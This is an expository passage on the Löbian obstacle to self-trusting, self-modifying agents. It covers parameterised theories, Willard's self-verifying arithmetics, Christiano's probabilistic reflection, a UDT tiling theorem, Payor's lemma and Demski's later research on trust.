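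K proves no more about ordinary numbers than PA does. If we add the axiom that κ is 0, K's extra axioms become trivial and only PA is left, so any theorem of K that does not mention κ is a theorem of PA. K therefore does not prove Goodstein's theorem. But it does prove "if κ > 0, then every Goodstein sequence reaches 0", which is enough for the restated goal because that goal holds trivially when κ = 0. So an agent using K can rely on the reservoir's Goodstein outlet after all.

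The restriction on goals is more limiting. A goal fits K only if the agent can prove the κ = 0 case without trusting a successor. "Never overflow" meets this condition easily. "Somebody presses the button" does not mention κ, so the agent would have to prove it in PA. It therefore presses the button at once unless it can predict a later press in some other way. This avoids the procrastination paradox, but it also prevents the agent from leaving a task that has no deadline to a successor it trusts only for its proofs. "Whenever the reservoir fills, it later drains" becomes "every filling before step t+κ is later followed by draining". An agent that finds the reservoir already full must make sure that it drains, without counting on its successors.

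K only partly provides the trust that the chains lack. An agent using K can approve its own unchanged code for the next step. It can also use another K-agent's theorems about numbers, on the condition that κ > 0. But if a copy acts at the same step t and proves that nothing overflows before t+κ, the first agent can conclude only that nothing overflows before t+κ−1, because trusting the copy's proof loses one step. Each agent would need the other's proof to cover one more step than its own.

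### Arithmetics that prove their own consistency

Dan Willard, an American computer scientist, weakened the axioms instead. Löb's proof assumes that a theory can turn any proof of A into a proof that A is provable. The new proof is longer, and its code is a far larger number. A theory that cannot prove that such large numbers exist may escape both Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem.

Willard's systems start from operations such as subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than their inputs. They can still express "x times y is z" by stating that z divided by y is x with no remainder, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Without an axiom guaranteeing such products, Willard could use the diagonal lemma to add an axiom stating the system's own consistency, and the resulting system is consistent. He could also include rephrased versions of all the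 Π1 theorems of PA, so the systems are not weak in every respect.

How much a system must give up depends on which proofs its consistency claim covers. Some versions keep the axiom that any two numbers have a sum, but their claim covers only proofs that don't use lemmas, which can be enormously longer than ordinary proofs. Work by Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay shows that a system that asserts its consistency for ordinary proofs must give up even the axiom that every number has a next one.

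This is a serious limitation for an agent, because reasoning about programs consists largely of claims about all possible inputs. For example, a program that controls the gates might multiply the water's depth by the reservoir's area. Willard's systems can confirm a particular product but cannot prove that the multiplication succeeds for all depths.

Even an agent that knows its copy's theory is consistent does not get its license, because it cannot use the usual argument to conclude that the copy's proofs of safety are right. On the C chain, a parent moves from "the successor's theory is consistent" to "its Π1 theorems are true" by noting that any counterexample would give the successor a calculation that refutes the theorem. The code of that calculation is a large number, and Willard's systems cannot prove in general that such a number exists.

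### Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem concerns provability, and Armstrong observed in 2013 that the corresponding statement about probabilities is false. A reasoner can prove the sentence "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1" if it knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and that it is nearly certain of whatever it can prove. These facts let it prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 0.9, so the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the reasoner would then have to accept 0 = 1. An ordinary theory cannot prove "if I prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because ruling out that condition would mean proving its own consistency.

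Löb's proof fails because a reasoner cannot always know the exact values of its own probabilities. If it gives A a probability of at least 0.9, it can be certain that this probability is above any given number below 0.9, such as 0.8999, but not always that it is at least 0.9, because the value may be exactly 0.9. So the proof can derive A only when the diagonal sentence B passes a slightly higher threshold than the one in B's definition, and the proof's last steps no longer follow.

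Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) presents a system by Christiano that can determine its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The sentence is true if the system assigns it 29 per cent and false if it assigns it 30 per cent, so any definite answer seems to refute itself. Christiano's system assigns it 30 per cent and is certain that this figure lies between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, but it remains unsure whether the figure is slightly below 30.

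A fixed-point theorem shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists but gives no way to compute it. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would not count as resolved without a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

The button example shows one reason for his caution. Fallenstein and Soares warned that the system is vulnerable to almost the same paradox, and a short calculation supports their warning. Let all the agents share one probability assignment P. Let S(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button", and let agent n press exactly when P gives S(n) a probability below 0.9.

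1. Suppose P gives S(n+1) a probability below 0.9. Then P is certain that it does, and so is certain that agent n+1 presses. It therefore gives S(n) probability 1.
2. Suppose P gives S(n+1) a probability of at least 0.9. S(n+1) implies S(n), so S(n) also has a probability of at least 0.9.
3. Either way S(n) has a probability of at least 0.9, whatever n is. So no agent presses the button.

The result does not depend on the threshold being 0.9. If the threshold is 0.999, every agent is at least 99.9 per cent confident that a later one will press, but none does.

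A comment under Yudkowsky's post raises a different problem. Let G be the sentence "P gives G a probability below 0.1". An agent must choose between $5 and a gamble that pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true. G has probability 0.1, so the gamble is worth about $9. But if the agent is certain it will take the $5, Christiano's principle doesn't constrain its beliefs conditional on gambling, so it may think G would be likely if it gambled. In that case it takes the $5, as it expected. The principle makes the agent right about its own probabilities but doesn't ensure that it makes good decisions.

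### A tiling theorem for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues set logic aside and ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to change itself. Most such agents would. Suppose a being that predicts the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. But once the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay.

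Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this motive by judging each act from the agent's original beliefs, as a commitment made in advance. Dai's UDT 1.0 chooses one act at a time, while his UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, with an act for every possible observation.

To show that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, Demski and colleagues need only assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on how an agent behaves and not on how it came to behave that way. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that fixes its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee, which is the kind of trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle requires.

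UDT 1.0 comes closer, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. An agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory, learns that this is its second turn, and chooses again. Two greens earn $10, two reds $5, and a mixture nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, pressing red is best, and the agent would do better to rewrite itself. The main theorem therefore rests on these assumptions:

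- A self-modification changes the agent's response to one other observation and cannot force further modifications.
- Rewriting oneself to do something is worth exactly as much as doing the same thing without the rewrite.
- The agent is certain that the act which is best on its own is also best in combination with the best act elsewhere, which excludes cases like the buttons.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which acts this will lead to.
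- The agent expects the result of its own maximising to be at least as good as the best pair of acts it could name now. Demski and colleagues call this faith in joint argmax.

The proof shows that a rewrite is worth no more than the best act without one. The rewrite is worth no more than the best pair of an act now and a fixed act later. By the last assumption, that pair is worth no more than the best act now followed by whatever later act the agent's own maximising selects for the pair. By the assumptions about coordination and self-knowledge, the agent will choose this later act anyway. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for rewriting, so an agent that finds a rewrite exactly as good might still carry it out.

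Faith in joint argmax plays much of the role that the soundness schema played in the proof-based argument. It lets the agent infer how good its later self's choice will be from a general description of how that self chooses. Löb's theorem does not rule it out, but Demski and colleagues regard it as a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

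Another weakness they list is that the agent's beliefs must cover its own expectations. This calls for something like Christiano's system, which is not computable. An agent with limited time to think also starts with almost arbitrary beliefs, so "what I would have committed to at the start" is a poor guide. To address this, they turn to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not yet had time to settle, but they had only conjectures about how to prove a tiling theorem in that setting.

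### Why Demski left the proof-based approach

In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski invited people to work on tiling with him and said that, of the people who had worked on it, he knew of no one else who still did. A reader, Towards_Keeperhood, asked him how important the Löbian obstacle was (*All of Towards_Keeperhood's Comments + Replies*). Demski answered that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling", because probabilistic results seemed likely to be strong enough and their solutions looked much less suspicious. He also thought it was a mistake to try to prove every act safe, and preferred to prove safety properties of the whole system and that these properties persist.

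The 2025 theorem only partly supports this judgement about where progress is likely. Its proof is short and contains nothing as odd as a guard about contradictions in set theory. But the D and C chains need no assumption like faith in joint argmax, and in the proof-based setting a parent can approve a successor without estimating how well it will do.

Demski kept Löb's theorem for one use, cooperation between agents. Suppose two exact copies each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Let A be "both cooperate". Their code guarantees that if A is provable then A is true, and T can prove this, so by Löb's theorem T proves A. Given enough time to search, both copies find the proof and cooperate, though neither trusts the other's theory.

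For this purpose he hoped to replace Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma, which states that if T proves □(□A → A) → A, then T proves A. The proof takes a few lines:

1. T proves A → (□A → A) by logic, and so □A → □(□A → A).
2. With the hypothesis, T proves □A → A.
3. So T proves □(□A → A), and by the hypothesis again, A.

The proof of Payor's lemma never uses □A → □□A, the step at which a probabilistic reasoner loses a little precision. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) describes □A → A as trust in A. In these terms, Löb's theorem derives A from a proof of trust in A, while Payor's lemma derives A from a proof that A holds if trust in A is provable.

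In January 2026, Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* reported a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he called an incremental improvement. The 2025 theorem treats self-modifying acts as a separate class whose effects are certain. *Communication & Trust* assumes that any act might disrupt the agent's computation, which is closer to the situation of a machine that anything around it might damage.

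*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption that Demski and colleagues found hardest to defend. It allows the agent's estimate of its own maximising to fall short of the best pair, and claims that the average gap shrinks to zero for an agent that keeps learning. If the claim holds up, the agent no longer has to know in advance how good its future choices will be.

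Demski's plans have moved further from the self-modifying agent. *Abram Demski*, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI. The project is about when one should trust the other. Because neither inductor built the other, this is close to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted from naturalistic trust.
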